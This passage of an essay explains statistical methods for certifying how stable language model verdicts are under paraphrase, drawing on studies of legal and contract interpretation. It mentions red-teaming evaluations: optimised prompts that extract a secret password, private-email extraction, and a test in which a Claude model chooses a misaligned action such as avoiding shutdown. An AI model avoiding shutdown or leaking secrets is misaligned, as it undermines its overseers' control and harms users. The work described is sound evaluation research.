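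These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for topic labels. If a swap changes what a sentence in a sports report means, the text can still be a sports report, and the model should then give it the same label. Rewording a question about one term is riskier, because changing a single word can change the question's meaning.

### A flip cannot decide whether the question changed

When a search returns a flip, the defender of the model has an obvious reply: the new wording must have asked something different, or the model would have given the same answer. Accepting this would make every model stable. It amounts to replacing the permitted set P with

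P′ = {w ∈ P : v(w) = v(w₀)},

and worst-case stability over P′ holds by definition, for a good model, a bad one or a coin that someone tosses once for each wording.

Rational choice theory has a similar difficulty. It requires people to evaluate an object the same way however it is described. Fisher argues that many apparent violations may not be violations, because the person may not have recognised that the descriptions were equivalent, or the descriptions may have been of different objects. That is plausible in particular cases, but it needs a test of whether the objects are the same that doesn't depend on the person's choices, because otherwise any violation could be explained away.

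A flip can still justify rechecking a wording. Someone who sees the guard model's score jump on "unauthorized access" may notice a difference in meaning that the filter missed. To exclude the wording fairly, they have to state that difference without mentioning the verdict, then exclude every other wording with the same difference, including those whose verdicts matched the reference.

The simplest protection is to fix the set of permitted rewordings before the first query. If a search generates new wordings as it runs, the tester can't list them in advance but can still fix the rule for admitting them. The tester can then mix the rewordings that changed the model's answer with ones that didn't, and send them all to raters without saying which are which, because raters who know they are seeing only rewordings that changed the answer may hunt for differences. *Preserving Semantics in Textual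 Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports both the share of attacks that pass an automatic filter and change the label, and the smaller share that people also accept as preserving the meaning. A large gap between the two means that the search has mostly been finding rewordings that the filter wrongly accepts.

### People as a control

How people answer the two wordings is another source of evidence that doesn't depend on the model. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which half the respondents were asked "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half were asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% answered no to allowing the speeches but only 46% answered yes to forbidding them. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic) gives 75%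 and 54%, probably because these figures leave out people with no opinion. A majority opposes the speeches under both wordings in the second pair of figures, but only under the "allow" wording in the first. So even with people, the sorting rule can decide whether there was a flip.

*Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples of people, and that the effect appeared across ten countries and seven languages. Two-way entailment would treat "forbid" and "not allow" as equivalent. Rugg's own explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic suggests two possible explanations. One is that "allow" implies approval as well as permission, in which case the questions differ in meaning. The other is that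 people without strong views decline to endorse either option, in which case the questions need not differ in meaning.

So a shift in people's answers isn't enough to remove a wording from the permitted set, because people may be making a mistake too. A developer whose rules say "forbid" in one place and "do not allow" in another would want to know if a model treats them differently. The absence of a shift is more useful, because if a rewording doesn't change people's answers but reverses the model's, it is hard to attribute the reversal to a change in what the question means.

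Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made this comparison with nine models, all now old. They added misspellings and scrambled letters to survey questions, changes that earlier research had found not to affect people. Every model's answers shifted significantly under at least some of these changes. Models trained on human feedback usually shifted more under them than the versions without that training, but less under changes known to sway people, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid".

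Li and colleagues gave people and models the same instruction changes, which they had sorted beforehand into "neutral" ones that they expected people to ignore, such as synonyms, punctuation and the order of the labels, and "sensitive" ones, such as added definitions or a request for a confidence score. Two of the changes expected to be neutral affected people anyway. Reversing the order of the labels shifted their ratings of how offensive a text was, and misspelling the labels shifted their judgments of emotion. Changing a conjunction or using capitals made no significant difference on either task. The evidence for the two effects is fairly weak, because each person rated 20 texts and the statistical test treated all the answers as independent. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a change won't affect people's answers just because it looks trivial.

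The results of human controls also depend on when and where they are run. Frankovic reports that in a 1989 US survey about a speech by an "admitted communist", 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it, so the usual gap between the two wordings had vanished. Silber and colleagues asked people in eleven countries whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against religion or "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six countries. A court that wants to know how Americans understand a policy should therefore use American raters and controls, and a developer with users in many countries may need a separate check for each main group of users.

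## Computing what a sample of paraphrases supports

Suppose a tester fixes the permitted set for the trampoline question, draws 200 wordings independently from a published sampling distribution D, and puts each to the model once. If the model gives the reference verdict on 190 of them, the observed agreement is 95%. Another 200 wordings would probably give a slightly different figure, so a certificate has to include a range. Statisticians have had a standard way to calculate such a range since 1934.

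### From a count of flips to a bound

As before, f is the flip rate, the probability that a wording drawn from D reverses the reference verdict. If the draws are independent, the probability of seeing exactly k flips in n wordings is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] f^k (1 − f)^(n−k).

The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the flip rate f based on the observed count. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. For 10 flips in 200, the limits are about 2.4% and 9.0%, so average agreement is between 91.0% and 97.6% at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that a tester who repeated the procedure on many fresh samples would get an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

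A quicker textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed agreement. It gives 92.0% to 98.0% here. The formula fails when there are no flips, because the interval then shrinks to exactly 100%, and no sample can justify that certainty.

The exact calculation is easy in that case. The chance of no flips in n independent draws is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound of

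1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. With no flips in 300 wordings, f is at most about 1% at 95% confidence. The bound is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% chance of error is on the side of underestimating f. The two-sided interval for the same data reaches 1.2%, so a certificate should say which kind it uses.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, gives the same rule for drugs and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove that a drug has none. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the studies looked for side effects. In a paraphrase test, thoroughness depends largely on the sorting rule. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Clopper-Pearson intervals to harmful replies and found the same limit, with a lower bound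 of zero when the sample contained no harmful reply. A sample of 300 wordings with no flips likewise fits both a model that never flips and one that flips on one wording in 200.

A tester who wants to show that f is at most 1% needs 299 wordings with no flip, 473 with one flip or 628 with two. The tester has to choose one of these plans before starting, because someone who draws 299, sees one flip and continues to 473 has two chances to pass. A model with a flip rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many rewordings of its prompts an evaluation needs, which a tester could use to plan the sample.

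### Lumos, a language for writing such tests

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for certifying language models by independent sampling. The first line of a Lumos program sets the confidence level, the number of observations and the statistical method, such as Clopper-Pearson. The next lines describe how to draw one random prompt, query the model and score the reply. Lumos runs these lines the specified number of times, always from the same starting state, and calculates a confidence interval from the scores.

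The prompts come from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. The program picks items at random, with probabilities that the programmer sets, and inserts their text into a template. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test word meanings, but their method could be used on the trampoline question. One item could hold "installing" and "putting in", another "is" and "counts as", and the program would record whether each resulting question got the reference verdict. Anyone could then work out the sampling distribution from the program, which is much harder to do when the paraphrases come from a chatbot.

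The interval is valid only if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that outside tools carry nothing over between runs and stay unchanged during the test. A chatbot that remembers earlier chats violates the first requirement, and a provider that updates its model partway through violates the second. Asking a model for 300 different paraphrases in one reply also breaks independence, because each paraphrase depends on the ones before it. A Lumos program can call a tool that rewrites prompts, but the language can't check that the rewrites keep the original meaning. If they don't, the interval will describe the wrong set of questions even though the arithmetic is correct.

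The published results are mostly about models that fail often. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. Qwen-VL, which also reads images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. A few observations are enough to show that failures are common, but showing that they are rare takes far more data. For example, ten flips in twenty wordings would put the flip rate at 27% or more.

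Chaudhary and colleagues argue that isolated failures are inevitable with so many possible prompts, and that statistical certification offers "the strongest attainable guarantees" for real deployments. That may be right for users with no stake in the wording, but a litigant could exploit the failures.

### Two thousand paraphrases from twenty seeds

Paraphrases are often less independent than they look. A tester might write 20 starting wordings, or seeds, and have a model produce 100 variants of each. Variants of one seed share much of its structure, so if one changes the verdict, the others are more likely to change it too.

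Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who attend the same clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that ignoring such clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow, and that if everyone in a cluster is identical, there is no point in measuring more than one of them. The intra-cluster correlation r measures how close the data are to that extreme. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With c wordings in each cluster, the variance of the estimated average is larger than for independent wordings by a factor of about

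1 + (c − 1)r,

which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of wordings by it gives the number of independent wordings that would be equally informative.

For 20 clusters of 100 wordings and a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the design effect is 20.8, so the 2,000 wordings are worth about 96 independent ones. If 95% of them agree with the reference verdict, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point under a formula for independent draws. Even a small correlation matters when the clusters are large. With 1,000 observations per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the margin of error should be 3.3 times as wide as that formula gives.

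Adding more variants of the same seeds barely helps. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty seeds are equivalent to at most 20/0.2 = 100 independent wordings, even with a million variants of each. Two hundred seeds with ten variants each make 2,000 wordings, equivalent to about 714 independent ones. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same advice for trials in classrooms and hospitals, where the number of clusters usually matters more than their size.

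Repeated runs of one wording form a cluster too, so 200 wordings with ten runs each are not 2,000 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that margins of error that allow for repeated runs can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. Tripling the margin is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent observations.

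The tester can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no flips. If all 2,000 wordings agree, the rule of three puts f below 0.15%, but that bound holds only if the wordings are independent. A safe alternative is to pick one variant of each seed at random and ignore the rest. If the seeds are independent draws, this leaves 20 independent wordings and a bound of about 14%.

The tester could instead narrow the claim. If the 20 seeds were chosen by hand and the certificate covers only their variants, differences between seeds are part of the distribution and no longer a source of sampling error. The tight bound is then justified if each variant is a fresh, independent draw. The same 2,000 answers can support a strong claim about paraphrases of the 20 listed questions but only a weak one about paraphrases in general.

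### Certifying many terms, and serving other users

A developer's rules may contain a hundred terms, and a 95% confidence level for each term doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole list. Suppose the flip rate is just over 1% for every term and the developer tests each with 300 wordings. Each term has about a 5% chance of showing no flips, so around five of the hundred will probably get a false certificate of "at most 1%". The problem gets worse if the developer publishes only the terms that passed, because readers see the five certificates without the 95 failures.

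The usual correction uses the fact that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5% over 100 terms, the tester allows each term a 0.05% chance of error. With no flips, the bound for each term becomes about 7.6/n instead of 3/n, so a bound of 1% requires about 760 wordings per term. The correction doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so it works even if the tester uses the same sentence patterns for every term. The number of wordings per term grows slowly with the length of the list, but 100 terms still require about 76,000 queries.

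A change of users is harder to correct for. Suppose that 1% of the wordings from a paraphrasing model are casual, that half of the casual ones flip the verdict, and that no others do. The flip rate is then 0.5%, so a certificate that it is at most 1% is true. If 60% of homeowners' wordings are casual in the same way, their flip rate is 30%, although the certificate is still true for the paraphrasing model's wordings.

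A bound from the test can be extended to users if the tester knows how different the two distributions are. If no wording is more than ten times as likely among users as in the test, the flip rate among users is at most ten times the rate in the test. In the homeowner example, casual wordings became 60 times as common, and the flip rate rose by the same factor. A developer with logs of real questions could estimate such ratios for broad groups of wordings. But users may use wordings that the test could never have produced, and then no finite ratio exists.

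### One wording in 10,000

Suppose the sampling is sound, with independent draws, one term and the right users, and that 1 in 10,000 wordings flips the verdict. A sample of 300 will contain no flips 97% of the time, since 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97. The tester will then correctly certify that f is at most 1%, even though the model is not stable in the worst case.

If 1 in 10,000 wordings flips the model's reading, someone who tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding a flip, and someone who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance. A search that learns from the model's replies may need far fewer. To certify with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 random wordings without a flip, and flips could still occur at a lower rate.

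The bound approaches zero as the sample grows but never reaches it. For any sample size n, a tester will miss a flip rate of 1 in 20n about 95% of the time. If the permitted set is a finite list, the tester can draw from it without repeats, but a sample of 30% of the wordings will still miss a single flip on the list with probability 70%. To have a 95% chance of catching that flip, the tester has to test 95% of the list.

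### What probabilities add to verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the model came to the other answer. Suppose two models each give the reference verdict on 300 wordings, where the verdict is the more probable answer. The probability of the opposite answer never exceeds 2% in the first model but reaches 48% in the second. The rule of three gives both models the same bound, although the second seems much more likely to change its verdict on a similar wording.

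Probabilities also separate the effect of wording from chance. If a model gives the contrary answer 5% of the time on every wording, a test that takes one random reply per wording will show a flip rate of about 5%, even though the wording has no effect on the probability.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one reply per request can greatly understate how many requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

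They then had another model write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewriting often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one published example, the worst of the 25 rewrites raised that probability from about one in a million to 19% in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Some of the published rewrites use stronger words than the original, so part of the change may come from a difference in meaning. Despite the large changes in probability, a tester who took one reply from each of the 25 rewrites could have seen no difference between most of them.

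The simplest way to get the probability of each answer is to read the model's token probabilities for "yes" and "no", but many companies don't provide them. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used models to extract facts from police crash reports, compared two leading commercial models and found that neither vendor's interface gave token probabilities, so it relied on probabilities the models stated in words. The paper notes that token probabilities describe a model's choice of words and not its belief about the event. A stability test depends on the choice of words, so a stated probability is a poor substitute. A model that gives a probability of 70% might still answer "yes" every time.

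Without token probabilities a tester can run each wording repeatedly, but 100 runs can barely distinguish a contrary probability of 1% from zero. Importance sampling is more efficient. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply to undo the change. If s(x) is the probability of reply x in the altered model, p(x) is its probability in the original, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N replies is

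(1/N) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i)/s(x_i).

A reply that is 100 times as likely in the altered model therefore counts one hundredth as much. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It could in principle estimate the probability of a rare contrary verdict, but it requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering. With such a model, the probability of a final "yes" depends on the reasoning it has just written, so a tester has to average over many lines of reasoning.

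With a probability for each wording, the tester can ask about the worst of n future wordings. If F(τ) is the share of wordings whose contrary probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent wordings exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the worst cases in the rest well. They appear to have split the rewrites at random, which would put versions of nearly every request on both sides, so this is better evidence about new rewrites of familiar requests than about new requests. If no wording in the sample exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the formula predicts zero risk for any n. Estimating the risk for such a τ requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

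### Forecasting the worst wording from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, supplied such an assumption. Their Gumbel-tail method predicts how likely an unwanted behaviour is on the worst of n queries, from a much smaller sample of m queries:

1. For each query, find the probability p_i that the model shows the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ_i = −log(−log p_i), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
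3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that would score above each. For the i-th highest, this is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

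The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, log S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give a reason to expect this family, by analogy with how a model's error falls as training grows, but the assumption still has to be checked against data.

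They tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, they generated 100,000 queries, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. They also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores instead of just the highest ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

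The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

Another of their experiments is closer to a yes-or-no verdict. They gave a Claude model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown, and varied the instructions before the question. An instruction counted as a failure if it raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%. From samples with no failures, they forecast how common failures would be. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal fit by a factor of more than 10,000. A factor of 11 is a large error, but the rule of three gives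 only an upper limit when a sample has no failures, not an estimate.

The method could also apply to the probability of a contrary verdict, though Jones and colleagues did not test this. They varied attack queries and instructions, not paraphrases of one question. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 wordings, finds no flip, and fits a line on which one wording in 100 has a contrary probability above 1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 5%. On the Gumbel assumption, the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of wordings grows tenfold. Here it falls from 4.6 to 3.0, so the factor is 0.65, and the line continues as follows.

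| One wording in | has a contrary probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 44% |
| 10,000,000 | 58% |

The contrary answer passes 50% and becomes the verdict at about one wording in 2.5 million. This figure is very sensitive to the data. If the probability at one in 1,000 were 4% instead of 5%, the first flip would move to about one in 19 million. Both figures also require extrapolating further than the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tried. They are useful as a warning that flips may exist, or for comparing two models, but unlike the Clopper-Pearson interval, they have no stated confidence level, so they can't serve as a certificate.

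### Why the forecast fails for optimised wordings

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the forecast works. The tail has to stay close to a straight line up to the scale of deployment, and the sample has to include the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores. If a kind of wording is too rare to appear among 1,000 draws but common enough to appear among a million, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. Clusters cause a related problem because the ten highest scores might all belong to variants of one seed.

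This happens with ordinary inputs too. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply to real user prompts flagged as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

To see what optimised inputs do, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tested it with prompts meant to extract the password. A computer search had optimised 0.32% of these prompts against the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised ones, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one, and the forecast was again too low. They then fine-tuned the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. This worked because the training data also contained optimised prompts,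 which a tester can't supply without knowing what a future searcher will write.

The same difficulty applies to a contrary verdict. The line predicts the highest score among n wordings drawn from D, but a searcher who revises each wording in light of the last reply isn't drawing from D. The search might end at a wording with a probability of 1 in 10^20 under D. Random draws would practically never produce that wording, and a forecast for a million or a billion draws gives no information about it. A search could still reach it in a few hundred steps. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies, and they note that real attackers may adapt.

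## What tests by rewording have found about word meaning

Law professors and linguists have been testing models with reworded questions about legal language since 2024. The main tests cover five contract disputes, eight federal appeals and 138 short insurance stories, and nearly all the models tested are now old. The share of rewordings that changed a model's answer ranges from under 2% to about half. This range is due partly to real differences between the disputes and partly to how the researchers reworded the questions and read the answers.

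### Five contract disputes, 2,000 paraphrases each

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued for using models to read contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), where they used five disputes and 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, describes another test from the same article. Arbel and Hoffman gave models a whole loan agreement that had no clause on early repayment and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 their confidence that it allowed early repayment. Over many runs, the models clearly ruled out early repayment, but the court in the real case had found the agreement ambiguous.

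Twenty paraphrases are too few to rule out a flip rate as high as 14%, even if all 20 agree and the draws are independent. Jonathan Choi therefore extended the test in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), using Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of the same five disputes. Scher reports that GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in opposite answers to two versions of the same question.

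A finding like that proves that verdicts can flip, but two wordings out of 2,000 would be enough to produce it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) object in *Generative Gap Filling* that Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips. They calculated flip rates for GPT-4.1 from his published statistics, which give a range for some disputes and only an upper limit for others. The last column below adds the results that a test with 20 independent paraphrases would have produced at those rates.

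| Dispute | Paraphrases that flip GPT-4.1's verdict | Chance that 20 paraphrases contain no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Most stable | at most 1.8% | at least 70% |
| Second | at most 3.0% | at least 54% |
| Third | 2% to 9% | 15% to 67% |
| Fourth | 28% to 52% | under 0.2% |
| Fifth | 31% to 47% | under 0.1% |

Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own method, but their objection is fair, and the figures are more useful than just saying the model is unreliable. On two of the five disputes, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time. On another two, its verdicts were split almost evenly, which a test with 20 paraphrases would almost certainly have revealed. If 1.8% of paraphrases flip the verdict in a stable dispute, a test with 20 will usually find no flips, but a litigant who tries 39 at random has a better than even chance of finding one.

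They add that all five disputes come from the most contested questions in appellate litigation, so high flip rates on some of them are unsurprising. That may well explain the rates, but it doesn't help a court much. Parties litigate over a word when its application is contested, and those are the cases in which a judge would consider asking a model.

A more serious doubt is that paraphrases replacing the disputed term may ask about a different word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude reworded the whole scenario, including the question and the disputed term, and that some of the changes were substantial. If 2% of the paraphrases changed the question's meaning, they could account for every flip in the most stable dispute. Such paraphrases could explain a flip rate of 28% only if Claude changed the meaning far more often than the paraphrasing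 models described earlier seem to have done.

Arbel and Hoffman have since moved their main argument from consistency to accuracy. Grimmelmann and colleagues had objected that no experiment can show whether a model reads a legal text correctly, because nobody has an accessible record of the right answer. They also complained that supporters treat a persuasive output as proof of a principled process. To get a right answer to test against, Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated clause in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers recovered the clause about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. Models from different developers tended to agree under varied prompts.

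This is good evidence that a contract contains a lot of information about its missing terms and that models can use it. It is less relevant to whether a model reads a given word the same way when the question is reworded. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the language of the particular contract. Where the parties had chosen something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60%. A model that relies on general expectations may give consistent answers partly because it depends less on the text, and that consistency would be least welcome when the parties had written something unusual.

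### How the tester reads the answer

Choi judged models by the probabilities they assigned to answers rather than by the text they wrote, because the temperature setting affects how much that text varies. He used two methods. In one, he compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. In the other, he asked the model for a confidence from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes") and averaged the numbers it might give, weighting each by its probability.

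The two methods can give very different results. For one of the five disputes, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the verdict flips on at least 28% of paraphrases by the first method and on at most 3.5% by the second. The method may therefore account for much of the high rates in the table. It isn't clear which figure to believe, because asking for a number changes the prompt, and the first token can differ from what the model goes on to write. Arbel and Hoffman cite *My Answer Is C* (2024), which found that first-token probabilities and written answers disagreed more than 60% of the time in some models. Chatbot users see neither probability, so a certificate meant for them would have to be based on the written reply.

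A model's written replies can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert ran the landscaping prompt 100 times, got mixed replies, and concluded that ChatGPT's "lack of internal consistency" cast doubt on whether anyone could replicate its answers. Judge Newsom had seen a common core in similar variation. Scher thinks both were studying an artefact of temperature. That objection holds except at a temperature of 1 with no other adjustments, where the share of yeses in repeated runs directly estimates the probability of a yes. All 100 of Lee and Egbert's runs used the same wording, so they don't measure sensitivity to rewording.

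Scher's own test applied Choi's confidence method to eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, another US federal appeals court, decided between January 2023 and January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and GPT-4 Turbo answered them. One question was whether "charged with" in an extradition treaty includes non-formal charges. The scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, with another group between 50 and 100, and averaged 43. Many of the individual answers were a confident yes or no, although the average alone would suggest mild doubt.

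Answers split in much the same way in two more cases, on whether time in a security queue is "authorized attendance" at work and whether airport screeners are "law enforcement officers". But on whether a partnership that sells its partners' crops is engaged in "farming activity", the average score was 98.5 and the answers hardly moved. On the meaning of "function or duty" in a statute about vacant offices, no score fell below 99.79. The same model, tested in the same way, was very steady on some terms and swung between extremes on others, so a tester can't use a model's stability on one term to certify its reading of another.

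Scher also found a case in which the model answered consistently but a court disagreed with it. A tax statute makes people liable if they "receive", or have "on the date of the decedent's death", property from an estate. Across 100 paraphrases, GPT-4 Turbo overwhelmingly answered that the date applies to both verbs. The Ninth Circuit majority held that it applies only to the second. Which reading is better is open to argument, and the model's consistency does not settle it.

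Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods rather than the models. They found that it shrinks when another model judges the answers. Their argument is probably strongest for open questions, where a rigid scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for this error, though the gap between Choi's two methods shows that the choice of scoring still matters. Scoring seems unlikely to explain Scher's split cases, because GPT-4 Turbo had to reply with a number and a scorer would rarely confuse 0 with 100.

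### Nine ways to ask whether a claim is covered

Purushothama and colleagues avoided the problem of doubtful paraphrases by not using a model to write them. They started from 138 stories about insurance claims, which other researchers had based on 46 real policy scenarios. In one story, Steve's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his car's satellite navigation system. Purushothama and colleagues then ask the model whether the insurance covers Steve, considering how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". They end the prompt with a cue such as "Final answer is:", which pushes the model to answer at once.

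They put this final question in nine fixed formats and did not change the rest of each story. The 15 models included eight from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and fewer from each of the OLMo, Gemma and Mistral families. The others were GPT-2, from 2019, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Seven of the models had only the basic training on text, seven had also learned to follow instructions, and GPT-4 had further stages of training.

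For each prompt, the researchers added up the first-token probabilities of the answers that meant "covered", did the same for "not covered", and took the larger total as the verdict. They set the temperature to zero to remove random variation. Because they tried every permitted wording, one can read worst-case stability over these nine formats directly from the results instead of estimating it.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a story, the model answered "covered" to at least one of the nine formats and "not covered" to at least one other. It gave the same answer to all nine formats in only 9 combinations. Tossing a fair coin for every answer would have produced about 8 unanimous combinations.

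GPT-4 did best, but its consistency looks very different by an average standard than by a worst-case one. The majority verdict on a story is the one that most of the nine formats produced. GPT-4's answers matched it on all nine formats for 5 stories, on eight for 63, on seven for 57, on six for 9 and on five for 4. On average, then, its answers matched the majority verdict 82% of the time (1,022 of 1,242). By the worst-case standard, which requires the same verdict from every format, GPT-4 was consistent on only 5 of the 138 stories, under 4%.

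Even the 82% comes from a scoring method that favors the model. With nine answers and two possible verdicts, at least five must match the majority, so the score can't fall below 56%, and random guessing between the two would average 64%. Using the majority as the reference also gives the highest possible score on each story, so agreement with any fixed reference wording, such as the plain "yes or no?" format, would be the same or lower.

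There are also fewer unanimous stories than an average of 82% would suggest. If GPT-4's 220 minority answers had fallen at random across stories and formats, about 24 stories would have had none. Instead, most stories had one or two. GPT-4 is like the Scattered model in the earlier example, with a few flips on nearly every term. This is probably because some formats tend to produce minority answers whatever the story.

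### How much of this comes from negation

The next table shows how often each format produced the minority verdict, as a share of cases across all 15 models. Each share is Purushothama and colleagues' count divided by 2,070, the number of times each format was used.

| Format | Share of verdicts in the minority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
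| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

The four formats that contain "not" in the question or ask about disagreement make up 44% of the questions but produced 62% of all minority verdicts. The worst format contradicted the majority more often than it matched it. A model that ignored "disagree" and answered as if asked whether John is covered would produce this pattern. So would a model that replied "No" to mean that John isn't covered, because the scoring rule would count that reply as "covered".

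Some of the models gave the same verdict on almost every story. In the plain format, six of the 15 did so on at least 127 of the 138 stories, and three did so on all of them. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. A program that always answered "yes" would fail this test, because "yes" means "covered" in four of the seven yes-or-no formats and "not covered" in the other three. If the program also always chose A, its verdicts would split five to four on every story. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model's verdicts split five to four on 129 of the 138. Negated questions are useful in a test because they help detect models that repeat one answer, even if few real users would phrase a question that way.

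Purushothama and colleagues then removed the four formats that caused the most minority verdicts, the bottom four in the table. That left the two plain orders, the simple negation, the "agree" question and one of the multiple-choice versions. Over all 15 models, the share of stories with unanimous verdicts rose from under 1% to about a third. For GPT-4 alone, it rose to two-thirds.

| Measure for GPT-4 | All nine formats | Five mildest formats | A fair coin, nine formats | A fair coin, five formats |
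|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the majority verdict | 82% | 93% | 64% | 69% |
| Chance that two random formats agree | 69% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Stories with a unanimous verdict | 4% | 67% | 0.4% | 6% |

The awkward formats cause most of GPT-4's flips, but not all. The four removed formats account for at most 169 of its 220 minority answers, and 46 of the 138 stories still got both verdicts from the five that remain. Some improvement was certain, since fewer formats leave fewer chances to disagree. The researchers also chose which formats to drop after seeing the results. That is a reasonable way to find out where the flips come from, but if a certificate covered only the five mildest formats, critics could object that its author had excluded the formats that produced failures.

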